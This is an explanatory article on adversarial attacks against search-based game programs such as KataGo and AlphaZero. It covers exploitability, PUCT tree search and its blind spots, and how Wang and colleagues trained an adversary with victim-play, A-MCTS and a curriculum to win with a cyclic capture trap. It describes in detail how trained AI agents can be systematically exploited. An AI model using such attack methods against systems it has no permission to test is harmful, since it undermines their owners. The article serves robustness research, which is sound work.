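# Does search at play time remove the exploits of learned game-playing programs?

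## Exploitability, trained networks and search

Many of the strongest programs for Go, chess and poker combine a neural network with search. The network has learned from a very large number of practice games to suggest moves and judge who is ahead. Before each move, the program also searches by spending computing time trying out continuations from the current position. Trained networks have blind spots, and an opponent built to exploit them can sometimes repeatedly beat a program that defeats human champions. The best-known case is KataGo, an open-source Go program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that still won more than half its games when KataGo searched ten million positions before every move. Whether even more search would remove such a weakness depends partly on what "remove" means, and game theory provides the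 terms for defining it.

### What exploitability measures

Go, chess and two-player ("heads-up") poker are zero-sum games: whatever one player wins, the other loses. A strategy for such a game is a complete rule for playing it, which gives the probability of each possible action in every situation the player could face. Suppose player 1 has to announce her strategy in advance, and player 2 then picks the most damaging reply. The best average result that player 1 can still secure is the minimax value of the game:

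v₁ = max over σ₁ of [ min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂) ]

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two players' strategies and u₁ is player 1's average result. In a two-player zero-sum game, the value is the same whichever player has to announce their strategy first, so it is a fixed property of the game.

The most damaging reply to a particular strategy is its best response, written b₂(σ₁) when player 2 is the one replying. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define exploitability as the gap between the game's value and what the strategy earns against its best response:

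exploitability of σ₁ = v₁ − u₁(σ₁, b₂(σ₁))

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. A player who picks each hand a third of the time averages zero against anybody, and the opponent can hold her to zero by doing the same, so the minimax value is 0. Someone who always plays rock loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper, which gives an exploitability of 0 − (−1) = 1, the worst possible. If a player instead picks rock half the time and the other two hands a quarter of the time each, always playing paper wins half the rounds against her and loses a quarter, for an average gain of ¼. No other reply does better, so her exploitability is ¼. A best response does not have to be a good strategy, since always playing paper is itself as exploitable as a strategy can be, losing every round to scissors.

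The formula uses the game's minimax value, which is unknown for chess and Go from the starting position. Johanson and colleagues avoid the same problem in poker by having the players swap seats. The value over a pair of games is then zero by symmetry, and exploitability is the average amount that a best response wins across the two seats. For a game that ends in a win or a loss, scored as above, if an opponent wins a fraction w of its games while playing both colours equally, exploitability is at least 2w − 1. With a 90% win rate, it is at least 0.8. A 45% win rate is not evidence of exploitability by this measure, even if a weak opponent achieves it against a champion.

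Exploitability also measures only how badly a program does in the worst case, not how hard that case is to find. A chess program that plays perfectly apart from one losing line, which the opponent can always steer into, therefore has an exploitability of 1, the same as a program that resigns on the first move.

### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

Computing an exact best response is simple in outline. The algorithm first multiplies the responding player's payoff at each final position by the probability that the fixed strategy and chance lead there. It then works backwards through the game. Where the responding player has a choice, it takes the action with the highest total, and where the fixed strategy or chance decides, it adds up the totals of the branches. The total at the start of the game is the best response's expected winnings.

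This procedure visits every state of the game. Limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states for two players, and Johanson and colleagues put the time for one pass at ten years on a machine that handles three billion states a second. They made the calculation feasible with shortcuts, mainly by walking a much smaller tree that separates only the states an onlooker who sees no private cards could tell apart, and by reusing the looked-up probabilities for all the hands a player might hold. They then measured more than three dozen strategies, using ten years of processor time in total. Limit hold'em has since come closer to being solved than any other poker game that people play competitively. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, describe it as "essentially weakly solved", which means roughly that they have a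 strategy for it whose exploitability is close to zero.

The other games are too large for this calculation. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, gives chess about 10⁴⁷ states, which would take about 10³⁰ years at three billion states a second. In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet almost any whole number of dollars up to everything she has left, and the legal bets in one round depend on the bets in earlier rounds, so the tree of betting sequences is far too large to traverse. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, estimate that no-limit hold'em has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points and Go around 10¹⁷⁰. Search makes the calculation even harder, because it requires the program's response in every state, and a program that searches has no stored table of responses, so someone would have to run the search again in each position.

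Researchers can look for a good reply and measure how much it wins. Once one player's strategy is fixed, the game becomes a problem for a single learner, and a second program can practise against the first until it finds a reply that works. The fixed program is usually called the victim, and the program trained only to beat it is called the adversary. A true best response would win at least as much as the adversary does, so each successful adversary gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

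That lower bound can be well below the true figure, even against a very weak player. Timbers and colleagues tested their learning method against a player who acts completely at random in limit hold'em, where the true figure can be computed exactly. Summed over the two seats, a perfect response wins 8,800 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). Their method won 7,960. Local best response, an older technique that combines a shallow search with a hand-written rule for valuing poker positions, won 5,690.

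A failed attack is weak evidence of safety. An adversary that starts from random play loses nearly every game against a strong victim, so it has little to learn from and may never learn to exploit a weakness that exists. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) saw something like this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, where they alternately hardened a Go network and trained an adversary to beat it over nine rounds. The adversary did rather poorly in three of the rounds, but the one from the final round, which had more training, could beat every network in the series. Tseng and colleagues think the networks from those three rounds were no more robust than the last one, and that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training. Ordinary use is also a weak test. Go players, including professionals, had been practising with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody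 had exploited the weaknesses they found.

### What the network learns and what search adds

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and compete for the larger share of the board. KataGo's network takes a board position and produces two main outputs: a policy, which gives a probability for each legal next move, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning from that position. Researchers often call the parts that produce them the policy network and the value network, although in KataGo they share most of their layers.

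Both learn from self-play, in which the program plays against itself over and over. The method follows AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. At each move of a practice game the program runs a search, guided by the current network, and plays a move that the search favours. Afterwards the training adjusts the network in two ways: the policy output moves towards the choices the search made, and the value output moves towards the actual result of the game. Timbers and colleagues, who use the AlphaZero recipe for their own learner, write the quantity to be minimised as

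loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the game's result and v the predicted result, π is the spread of the search's effort over the possible moves and p the policy output, and the last term discourages large network weights θ. The improved network then guides better searches, whose games supply better training data, and the cycle repeats.

In self-play, a program trains against an opponent that is always trying to beat it. Idealised versions of this procedure provably converge to an unexploitable strategy, but real training runs have no such guarantee. The network trains only on the kinds of position that its own style of play produces, and an adversary can use legal moves to reach other kinds. As Wang and colleagues point out, self-play probably does find the easy exploits, so the ones that remain are those that a similar player would seldom find.

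The trained network stays fixed at play time, but the program can add search. KataGo uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass starts at the current position and moves down the tree, following a rule that balances moves that look good against moves that have been explored little, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update the average evaluation of every position along the path. After the last pass, the program generally plays the move with the most positions below it in the tree.

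One such pass is called a visit, and visits per move are the standard measure of how much a program searches. With one visit, the program does no search and plays the move straight from the policy output. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked plays at about the level of a top-100 European player with one visit, and is much stronger than the best humans with 4,096. Tseng and colleagues put the superhuman threshold for a later KataGo network at 64 visits. Ten million visits would take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

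These are estimates of ordinary strength, and the adversaries in Go show that a strong program can still be exploitable. Wang and colleagues' adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. This kind of loop, as in rock-paper-scissors, is called non-transitivity. A rating system such as Elo cannot represent it, because it gives every player one number and predicts that the player with the higher number will win. It was not obvious that strong Go programs would be part of such a loop. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises, so any loops should be among weak players.

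Wang and colleagues use the loop to test whether something counts as an attack. Anyone with enough hardware could beat KataGo by training a stronger Go player, but that would not reveal a specific weakness. An adversary that loses to amateurs cannot be beating KataGo through general skill. A win rate below one half can therefore matter, even though the exploitability formula gives it no weight, because a player that weak should win almost no games.

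### Three things "removed" can mean

The most modest claim is that one particular adversary, with its training finished, stops winning once the victim searches more. This is easy to test by playing the same match at increasing numbers of visits and measuring the win rate. Tseng and colleagues call the speed at which the victim's win rate improves its inference-compute robustness, where inference means running a network after training. For comparison, they also play the victim against a copy of itself held at a fixed amount of search. If extra visits help much less against the adversary than against the copy, search is doing little to overcome the weakness. But an attacker can also train a new adversary. The defences in their study, which changed the network's training or architecture, could stop existing attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries.

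A stronger claim is that no one can train a new adversary to beat the searching program with a feasible amount of computation. Tseng and colleagues also define a measure for this, training-compute robustness, which is the least computation needed to produce an adversary that wins a chosen share of games without using more computation per move than the victim. Each successful attack sets an upper bound on this number, so experiments can only lower the estimate. For a 50% win rate, the number is at most the computation used to train the victim, because repeating that training would produce an equal opponent. Search can raise the number without removing any weakness, because practice games against a searching victim take more computation. Wang and colleagues found that such victims were harder to exploit, with adversaries winning less often and attacks requiring more computation.

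The strongest claim is that search reduces exploitability to zero, so that no opponent can come out ahead. This is true in principle for chess and Go, because a search that covered the entire game would play perfectly, but no computer can perform enough visits for this to matter. Poker lacks even this theoretical guarantee because the cards are hidden, and searching from the current hand can make a player easier to exploit than it was without search.

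If an adversary wins most of its games against a program at some level of search, the program's exploitability at that level is above zero. If the adversary also took little compute to train, the result refutes the claim that exploits take a lot of compute to find. An adversary whose win rate falls to zero as the visits rise shows only that search defeats that adversary. No number of such failures can prove that a Go program is unexploitable, and how strongly they support the claim about compute depends on how hard anyone tried to train a replacement.

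## How tree search corrects a network and where it repeats its errors

A network that is wrong about whether a group of stones will survive the next twenty moves may still be right when the capture is one move away. Search applies the network to those later positions and uses the results to update the evaluation of the current one. This fails if search never visits the move that matters, or if the network is still wrong about the positions search reaches. More visits help in both cases, but the number needed ranges from a few hundred to more than any computer could perform, depending mostly on how Monte Carlo tree search allocates visits and combines their results.

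### One visit, step by step

For each legal move a from a position s in the tree, the program stores two running numbers: N(s,a), the number of visits that have gone through the move, and Q(s,a), the average evaluation that those visits brought back. It also stores the prior P(s,a), which is the probability that the policy network gave the move. At each position on its way down the tree, a visit takes the move with the highest score under a rule called PUCT:

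score(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and c is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. Q(s,a) favours moves that have done well so far. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is largest for moves to which the policy network gives a high probability and shrinks as a move is visited more. If the search stops visiting a move, its bonus slowly grows, because N(s) keeps rising while N(s,a) stays the same. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced KataGo, sets c to 1.1.

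This selection stage ends when the program reaches a position that is not yet in the tree and adds it (the expansion stage). The network's policy output provides the priors for the new position's moves, and its value output becomes the result of the visit. If the game is over, the program uses the actual result instead.

When the program updates the averages along the path, an evaluation of 0.8 for Black counts as 0.2 at positions where White is to move. If the next visit returns 0.20, a move that averaged 0.60 over nine visits drops to 0.56, while a move that averaged 0.60 over 9,999 visits drops only to 0.59996.

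The policy network influences the search throughout. Wu notes that if all the moves in a position have the same value, they receive visits roughly in proportion to their priors, the probabilities the policy network assigns them. So when the value network gives good and bad moves similar values, the search mostly reproduces those priors, however long it runs. It departs from them only when evaluations from deeper in the tree start to differ.

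### A saving move that gets no visits

Suppose one of the player's groups is in danger and only one move saves it. The policy network gives a prior of 0.9 to a move elsewhere on the board, and the value network rates that move at 0.9, although it actually loses. The saving move has a prior of 0.001. It has no evaluation yet, so the program has to assign it a starting value, say 0.7. Let c be 1, and let the remaining moves be bad enough that they take a negligible share of the visits. After N visits, nearly all of them to the wrong move, the scores are

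wrong move: 0.9 + 0.9 · √N / (1 + N) ≈ 0.9 + 0.9 / √N

saving move: 0.7 + 0.001 · √N

After 100 visits, the wrong move scores 0.99 and the saving move 0.71. After 10,000 visits, the wrong move still scores higher, at 0.91 to 0.80. The scores become equal after about 42,000 visits, and only then does the search first try the saving move.

Visiting the saving move once may not be enough to make KataGo play it. If the network rates the resulting position at 0.95, almost all further visits go to that move. But KataGo generally plays the move with the most visits, and the wrong move already has 42,000, so the saving move does not overtake it until about 84,000 visits in total. If the network rates the resulting position at only 0.75, the search returns to the wrong move and does not visit the saving move again until about 94,000 visits.

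The delay depends heavily on the prior. If we ignore the wrong move's small bonus, the search first tries the saving move after about (g / cP)² visits, where g is the gap between the two moves' values and P is the saving move's prior. Raising the prior from 0.001 to 0.01 would shorten the delay to about 570 visits, while lowering it to 0.0001 would lengthen it to about four million.

KataGo's actual rule has more terms, so the figure of 42,000 illustrates the mechanism but does not predict that program's behavior. In Wu's version, an untried move starts with the value of the current position minus 0.2 times the square root of the combined priors of the moves already tried. In the example, that gives 0.9 − 0.2 · √0.9 ≈ 0.71, close to the assumed 0.7. During training, KataGo also mixes random noise into the priors at the current position and guarantees a minimum number of visits to any move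 there that has received at least one. Both help training find moves that the network rates too low. They also weaken play, so Wu turns the exploratory settings off for practice moves where the search only has to play well.

Neglected moves also occur with real networks. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from Go game records, added one or two stones that didn't change who was winning, and looked for cases where the program switched to a move that even an amateur could recognise as bad. In one case, Black can kill a large white group with a single move, but KataGo with 50 visits saves four black stones instead. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the killing move's prior, which is too small for 50 visits to reveal how good the move is. With two added stones, they found such errors in more than 90% of the games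 they tried when the networks played without search, and in more than 58% when the programs used 50 visits.

These positions are artificial. Wang and colleagues object that the move history shown to the network implies that KataGo itself chose a pointless move one turn earlier, and that an attacker who could dictate the opponent's moves would have much easier ways to win. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how exploitable KataGo is in a real game. It is still good evidence that a low prior can make a short search miss an obvious move.

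### A capture that the value network misses until the end

In other positions the visits do go down the right lines, and the evaluations they bring back are wrong. Suppose the player makes a move that ignores a threatened group, after which the opponent can capture the group in about twenty moves, whatever the player does. The value network rates every position along the way at 0.9 for the player. It gives the correct value, 0, only when the capture is one move away. Of the first 10,000 visits to the move, perhaps 50 get that far. The average is then

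(9,950 × 0.9 + 50 × 0) / 10,000 = 0.8955

and the 50 correct evaluations have hardly changed it. The cyclic attack on KataGo also ends with the sudden capture of a large group.

Now suppose another move would have rescued the group, and that its value is 0.6. For the rescue to look better, the average of the losing move has to fall below 0.6. Even if every further visit to the losing move returned 0, this would take another 5,000 visits:

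10,000 × (0.9 − 0.6) / (0.6 − 0) = 5,000

This is a mirror image of a formula that Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman derive in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) for a winning move that the search has underrated. The number of correct visits needed to correct the average is proportional to the number of wrong visits already in it, so a search that finds its mistake later takes longer to recover.

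Ramanujan and colleagues also measured the effect in artificial games with two choices at each turn. They used UCT, an older and widely used form of MCTS that has no policy network and uses a different exploration bonus. In one setting, one opening choice led to a quick win, while the other looked good but allowed the opponent to force a win much deeper in the tree. UCT settled on the right choice after about 560 visits when the first evaluations happened to favour it, and after about 3,800 when they favoured the wrong one.

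Assuming that every further visit returns 0 is optimistic, because a search does not discover the whole capture at once. The correction starts at the bottom of the tree. The position just before the capture has had few visits, so a single 0 changes its average a lot, and visits one step higher shift towards the capturing move. The search then tries a different defence for the player, which the network also rates at 0.9, so it has to refute that one separately. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that with two choices at each turn, a search may have to examine 2^(d/2) different lines to establish a win d moves deep. For twenty moves that is 1,024 lines. A Go position can offer hundreds of legal moves rather than two, although the priors rule out most of them in practice.

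Averaging reduces error much more when the errors are unrelated. If each evaluation is off by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of n evaluations is off by about 0.1/√n, or 0.001 after 10,000 visits. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the paper that introduced AlphaZero, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) count this as a strength of MCTS because a neural network's errors tend to cancel out over a large subtree.

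That is true only of the part of the error that varies from one position to the next. If every evaluation in the subtree contains the same error b, plus an independent random part with standard deviation σ, then

error of the average ≈ b ± σ/√n

and more visits leave b untouched. In the example of the doomed group, b is 0.9 until the last move before the capture, and there is no random part to cancel. Shared errors of this kind are plausible in Go because the positions in a subtree have so much in common. Thousands of them may contain the same doomed group, with stones in different places elsewhere, and the same network evaluates them all.

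A program can make some of the shared error vary between evaluations. Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, randomly rotated or reflected the board before each evaluation so that the search would average over different biases. This helps with errors that depend on the board's orientation, but not with those that appear in all eight orientations. The search can correct those only by reaching positions that the network evaluates properly, or the end of the game.

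### What unlimited search guarantees

In a finite game, a search that keeps trying every move indefinitely converges on correct play. PUCT meets this condition as long as no prior is exactly zero. The bonus of a move that gets no new visits grows with √N(s), so it always overtakes the other moves' scores eventually. The search therefore reaches every final position, where the rules determine the result.

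Positions just before the end then get the right values. If a move is worse than the best one by an amount Δ, PUCT gives it only about c · P · √N / Δ of the N visits. Its share shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the position's average value approaches the value of the best move. The same reasoning applies one move earlier, and so on back to the current position. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved in 2006 that UCT finds the best move in the limit (recounted in Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022, *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*).

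The guarantee puts no useful limit on how long the search may take. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a problem on which UCT does extremely badly. A single player repeatedly chooses between stopping and going on. With twenty steps, stopping at once gives a reward of 0.95, stopping one step later gives 0.90, and so on down to 0, but going on every time gives 1. Until UCT tries going on every time, all its samples favor stopping earlier. It eventually finds the reward of 1, but the number of visits it needs grows faster than a double exponential in the number of steps.

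Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proof and extended the result to the PUCT rule. They show that if the search has visited one position on the chain m times, it must have visited the position before it at least (m / cD)² times, where D is the number of steps and c now includes the prior, which they set to one half for both choices. Once m is large enough, the requirement roughly squares with every step back towards the start. Before it first reaches the best outcome, the search needs at least

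2^(2^k) visits, where k = D − 1 − 2 log₂(cD), rounded down.

For twenty steps and c = 2, k is 8 and the minimum is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ visits. (The paper prints a larger number for this case, which does not follow from its formula.) A program that searched a two-choice tree of that depth exhaustively would examine about a million lines.

This bound applies to one tree that is very hard to search. A policy network that favoured continuing down the chain would shorten the search, and the bound does not apply to a program that avoids revisiting final positions. The chain is also a one-player problem. Nguyen and Ramanujan point out that a two-player game cannot have a single good ending hidden in this way, because a winning strategy has to work against every reply and so leads to a very large number of winning endings. The bound therefore does not predict how slowly search improves in an ordinary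 Go position. But worst cases matter more against an adversary, because its training rewards it for finding positions where the victim's search goes wrong.

Nguyen and Ramanujan also tested whether extra search could make decisions worse in a two-player game. They generated artificial games in which every position is a win for one side or the other, and varied the critical rate, which is the chance that an alternative to the best move turns a won position into a lost one. They ran UCT on 500 games for each combination of settings, with up to 100,000 visits. When the critical rate was 1, meaning every alternative lost, UCT's choices got worse with more search in every combination they report. At a rate of 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

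Nguyen and Ramanujan also prove that when the critical rate is 1 and the exploration constant is large enough, the decline can happen even if every evaluation is perfect. The search then spreads its visits almost evenly, so each average reflects the mix of wins and losses in the subtree, including lines that no competent player would choose. A few moves down, that mix is nearly the same whether the first move was winning or losing. It is still unknown whether this occurs with UCT in real games, although they estimate that 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled had critical rates above 0.9.

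### Search traps and alpha-beta search

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman had already found in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010) that UCT misses short forced losses in chess. They define a search trap as a position reached by a bad move, after which the opponent can force a win within a few moves. The trap's level is the depth of that winning strategy, and a complete search one move deeper is enough to detect it. Traps were common even in strong play. In 200 grandmaster games, stopped after 47 moves (counting White's and Black's separately), about 12% of the positions contained a trap of level 5 or lower.

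When allowed to examine as many positions as a complete search needed, UCT recognised traps at level 3 but had trouble at level 5 and above. On a scale where −1 is a certain loss, it rated the losing move in one position with a level-5 trap at −0.066 and its own favourite at −0.056. Even when UCT started inside the trap, so that every visit passed through it, and examined ten times as many positions as the complete search, it still typically rated the lost position above −0.15 for traps at level 5 or higher. UCT was searching the wrong positions. In the level-5 case, nearly 70% of its visits went deeper than the five moves that settled the game.

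Ramanujan and colleagues thought such traps unlikely in Go, where the player with more territory wins and games seldom end abruptly, but losing one large group can decide a game long before it ends. Their 2012 paper extended the idea to "soft traps", in which the opponent can force a large advantage instead of an immediate win, and found that 52% of 50 grandmaster chess games contained at least one. The ring-shaped group that KataGo loses in the cyclic attack fits this definition well. The chess experiments used UCT without a neural network, so the failure rates do not apply to KataGo, whose policy network can often direct the search straight to the winning reply.

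The complete search in these experiments was minimax, which values a position by the best line of play from it instead of by an average. On the player's turn, a position takes the highest value among the positions that can follow it, and on the opponent's turn, it takes the lowest. Alpha-beta search, the traditional method in chess programs, gets the same result faster by skipping branches that cannot affect the result.

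If alpha-beta could search deep enough to find a capturing sequence against every defence of the doomed group, the value of the losing move would drop to 0 immediately. Alpha-beta would not need 5,000 further visits to outweigh the thousands of evaluations of 0.9 elsewhere in the subtree. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives a small chess example in which a textbook version of MCTS fails to find a winning knight capture after 2,000 visits, while a simple alpha-beta search five moves deep finds it. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) also warns that averages can mislead a search when there is only one winning line.

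But minimax is more sensitive than averaging to independent errors. If a player has 100 equally good moves, and each evaluation has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the move that looks best will on average look about 0.25 better than it is. An average over the same 100 evaluations would be off by about 0.01. Silver and colleagues argue in favour of MCTS that alpha-beta carries the largest errors in a subtree up to its root. Ramanujan and colleagues describe simply replacing the averages in UCT with minimax values as very brittle.

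Alpha-beta was also a poor fit for Go because there are too many legal moves for a complete search to go deep, and for a long time nobody had a good way to evaluate the positions where the search stopped. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) adds that moves in Go can have long-term effects that a short tactical search does not easily reveal. A program that uses averaging can still play very well, even in a game as tactical as chess. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish, then a leading alpha-beta program, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

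Alpha-beta also has trouble with events just beyond its search depth, a problem chess programmers call the horizon effect. Chess programs reduce it by searching promising lines further and playing out captures and checks before evaluating a position. In the Go example, the capture is twenty moves away. If the search stops after ten moves and the network rates every position at that depth 0.9, the highest and lowest values are both 0.9, so alpha-beta returns the same wrong answer as MCTS.

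## How an exploit is found against an opponent that searches

To exploit a flaw in the victim's search, an attacker has to find a position where the search goes wrong and steer a game towards it. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to do both. It played about a million games against KataGo and learned whatever strategies won. Search makes this kind of training harder because predicting the victim's replies takes more computation and every practice game takes longer.

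### Training against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues train their adversary by a method they call victim-play. The adversary plays against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its network trains only on positions where it is the adversary's turn. In self-play, a program learns from both sides' moves, but here that would teach the adversary to imitate KataGo. Otherwise the training is much like KataGo's own, with the adversary searching before each move.

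The adversary has gray-box access to the victim, meaning it can run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but cannot read the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. KataGo's weights are public, but the researchers chose not to use them, so they started the adversary with random weights instead of as a copy of KataGo. They also expected a random start to encourage the adversary to look for weaknesses, whereas a copy of KataGo might have just become a stronger Go player. The adversary's network has six blocks of layers, compared with the victim's 40, and takes about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position.

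The random network loses almost every game at first, but it still learns about Go from those losses because KataGo's training method also has the network predict details such as which player will own each point on the board.

### Predicting the victim's replies

The adversary needs a different kind of search from KataGo's. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search uses one network for both players, and with enough visits it settles on the best reply for each of them. That is a poor way to look for traps. Suppose a trap wins the game unless the victim finds the one saving move, in which case the adversary loses. An ordinary search that sees the saving move will assume that the victim plays it, and so will value the trap at 0. But if the victim's policy network gives the saving move a probability of only 5%, a victim that plays straight from its policy will fall into the trap 95% of the time. The value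 of setting the trap is then

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

Wang and colleagues built this idea into a method called adversarial MCTS, or A-MCTS. The search uses the PUCT rule with the adversary's own network when the adversary is to move, and a model of the victim when the victim is to move. A-MCTS-S (for "sample"), the variant that needs the least compute, runs the victim's network once and draws a reply at random from the policy output. The averages in the tree count only finished games and positions where the adversary is to move, which are the positions its network has trained on.

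A-MCTS-S simulates the victim slightly inaccurately, even when the victim does no search. When KataGo plays without search, it averages its policy's output over several rotated and reflected copies of the board, and A-MCTS-S leaves out this averaging. A second variant, A-MCTS-S++, includes it, so simulating the victim takes up to eight times as much computation. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, A-MCTS-S++ did no better than A-MCTS-S.

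The bigger error is that both variants leave out the victim's search. If search lets the victim find the saving move 60% of the time, the trap is worth 0.4, but A-MCTS-S still values it at 0.95. A third variant, A-MCTS-R (for "recursive"), corrects this by running a new search for the victim at each of the victim's positions in the tree. If that search uses the real victim's settings, it models the victim perfectly, except that KataGo's search is partly random and may choose different moves in the same position. This multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. An adversary with 600 visits per move would need about 2.5 million visits to simulate a 4,096-visit victim in full, and six billion to simulate a victim with ten million visits.

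Wang and colleagues also propose training a copy of the victim's network to predict the moves that the searching victim makes against the adversary. This would take as little compute to run as A-MCTS-S. But copying the network requires its weights, which gray-box access does not provide, and they expect a predictor trained from random weights to need a very large number of games.

They trained their adversaries with A-MCTS-S, even against victims that searched. The adversary's network can make up for part of the model's error because it learns from the results of games against the real victim, which does search, but some error remains. A Go expert on the team examined ten games that the adversary had lost to a victim with 1,600 visits. In four of them, the adversary let the decisive group escape when it could have captured it immediately or on its next turn. Sometimes this happened because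 the model wrongly predicted that the victim would not defend, so that the capture could wait.

An earlier version of the adversary won all its test games with A-MCTS-R, which models the victim more accurately by fully simulating its search, and won fewer with A-MCTS-S++. The finished adversary won so often with A-MCTS-S that switching to A-MCTS-R made no difference against victims with up to 128 visits. At higher visit counts, A-MCTS-R required too much computation to test.

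### Simulating part of the victim's search

The recursive method does not have to reproduce the victim's whole search. To see how much was enough, Wang and colleagues used 50 games that the finished adversary had played against KataGo with a million visits per move. The adversary lost nine of them. In five of those losses, it had trapped a ring-shaped group and could have forced a win, but then made a mistake that let the victim break out.

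They went back to the last position in each game where the win was still certain and had the adversary choose its move again, using A-MCTS-R with varying amounts of simulated victim search. The adversary always had 600 visits. The last column of the table shows the approximate extra computation, which is those 600 visits multiplied by the number of simulated victim visits.

| Simulated victim visits | Positions where the adversary found the right move | Extra visits per adversary move |
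|---|---|---|
| 1 (policy only) | 0 of 5 | none |
| 10 | 2 of 5 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 3 of 5 | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 of 5 | 600,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 of 5 | 6 million |
| 100,000 | 5 of 5 | 60 million |

Once the adversary had found the right move in a position, it also found it at every higher setting. Three of the five mistakes could be repaired with 60,000 extra visits, which is 6% of what the victim uses per move. The other two took six and 60 times as many visits as the victim uses per move. An attacker limited to the victim's computation per move could therefore have avoided at most three of the nine losses, and only if the adversary had played the rest of each game correctly.

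The researchers also chose the five positions because the adversary had made mistakes in them, so the test cannot show whether A-MCTS-R would have lost any of the 41 games won by the method that uses less computation. A separate experiment with whole games avoids this problem. A weaker version of the adversary, using 128 visits, played a victim using 8,192 visits, with 48 games for each number of simulated visits tested. The adversary's win rate tended to rise with the number of simulated visits, even when that number was well below the victim's real one. The rise was uneven, which is unsurprising with so few games.

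### From weak networks to 131,072 visits

Wang and colleagues used a curriculum, a series of opponents of increasing strength, so that the adversary could win some games from early on. KataGo's developers have published networks from every stage of its training, so many weak opponents were available.

A first adversary, trained only against victims without search, won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. The team blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary against victims that followed the rule. This second adversary learned the cyclic attack. Its training began against an early six-block network without search and continued through ten later networks, also without search, ending with the strongest one available. The victim then kept that network but searched more, from 2 visits to 4, 8, 16 and eventually 131,072. The adversary moved to the next opponent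 when it won more than half its games against the current one, or more than three-quarters if that opponent used search.

The adversary's strategy changed considerably during training. Early on, it often beat the first network, but the team's Go expert could see no consistent plan in its wins. By about 220 million training steps, it was consistently beating the strongest network, which was playing without search. It lured the victim into building a large group with few liberties (empty points next to a group, which is captured when it has none left) and surrounded that group with stones that the victim could capture but often didn't. The group sometimes formed a ring, but more often did not. This strategy won almost no games against the same network when the network searched with 4,096 visits.

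Meanwhile, the adversary's win rate against the first network had begun to fall. That network doesn't seem to have been any better at detecting the danger. According to the expert's analysis, it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. So an adversary that beats a strong network in the curriculum won't necessarily beat the weaker ones. Each network has some weaknesses of its own, and the adversary can lose the ability to exploit an old opponent while it learns to exploit a new one.

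From about 270 million training steps, the adversary relied mostly on the cyclic attack, but it struggled against victims that search until nearly 500 million. The expert attributes this to its traps being too short. To beat the 4,096-visit victim, the adversary seemed to need at least three moves between the victim's last chance to save the group and the capture, and many of its traps at this stage had fewer. Towards the end of training, it began setting longer traps, and its results against searching victims improved sharply.

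After that, the adversary moved through the curriculum quickly. At 498 million steps, it had trained against victims with at most 256 visits. By the final version, at 545 million steps, it had reached 131,072. This 512-fold increase in the victim's search took less than 9% of the training steps, although those steps were by far the most compute-intensive.

### Approximate best response against AlphaZero

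Timbers and colleagues developed a very similar attack at about the same time. They call it approximate best response because a learner replaces the exact best response. Their algorithm also handles games with hidden information. In these games, each pass of the search starts by sampling the cards the opponent might hold, with probabilities calculated from the opponent's strategy. Go has no hidden information, so the method reduces to MCTS with a model of the opponent. As in A-MCTS-S, the model was the victim's policy output alone, while the real victim searched before every move.

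The victims were two Go programs trained with the AlphaZero recipe, both using 800 simulations (also called visits) per move. One learned its value estimates from the final results of games, and the other from the network's own estimates 25 steps later. The program that used final results was weaker, winning 23% of the games between them, but it was harder to exploit. The learner won roughly 20% of its games against it, compared with 40% against the stronger program.

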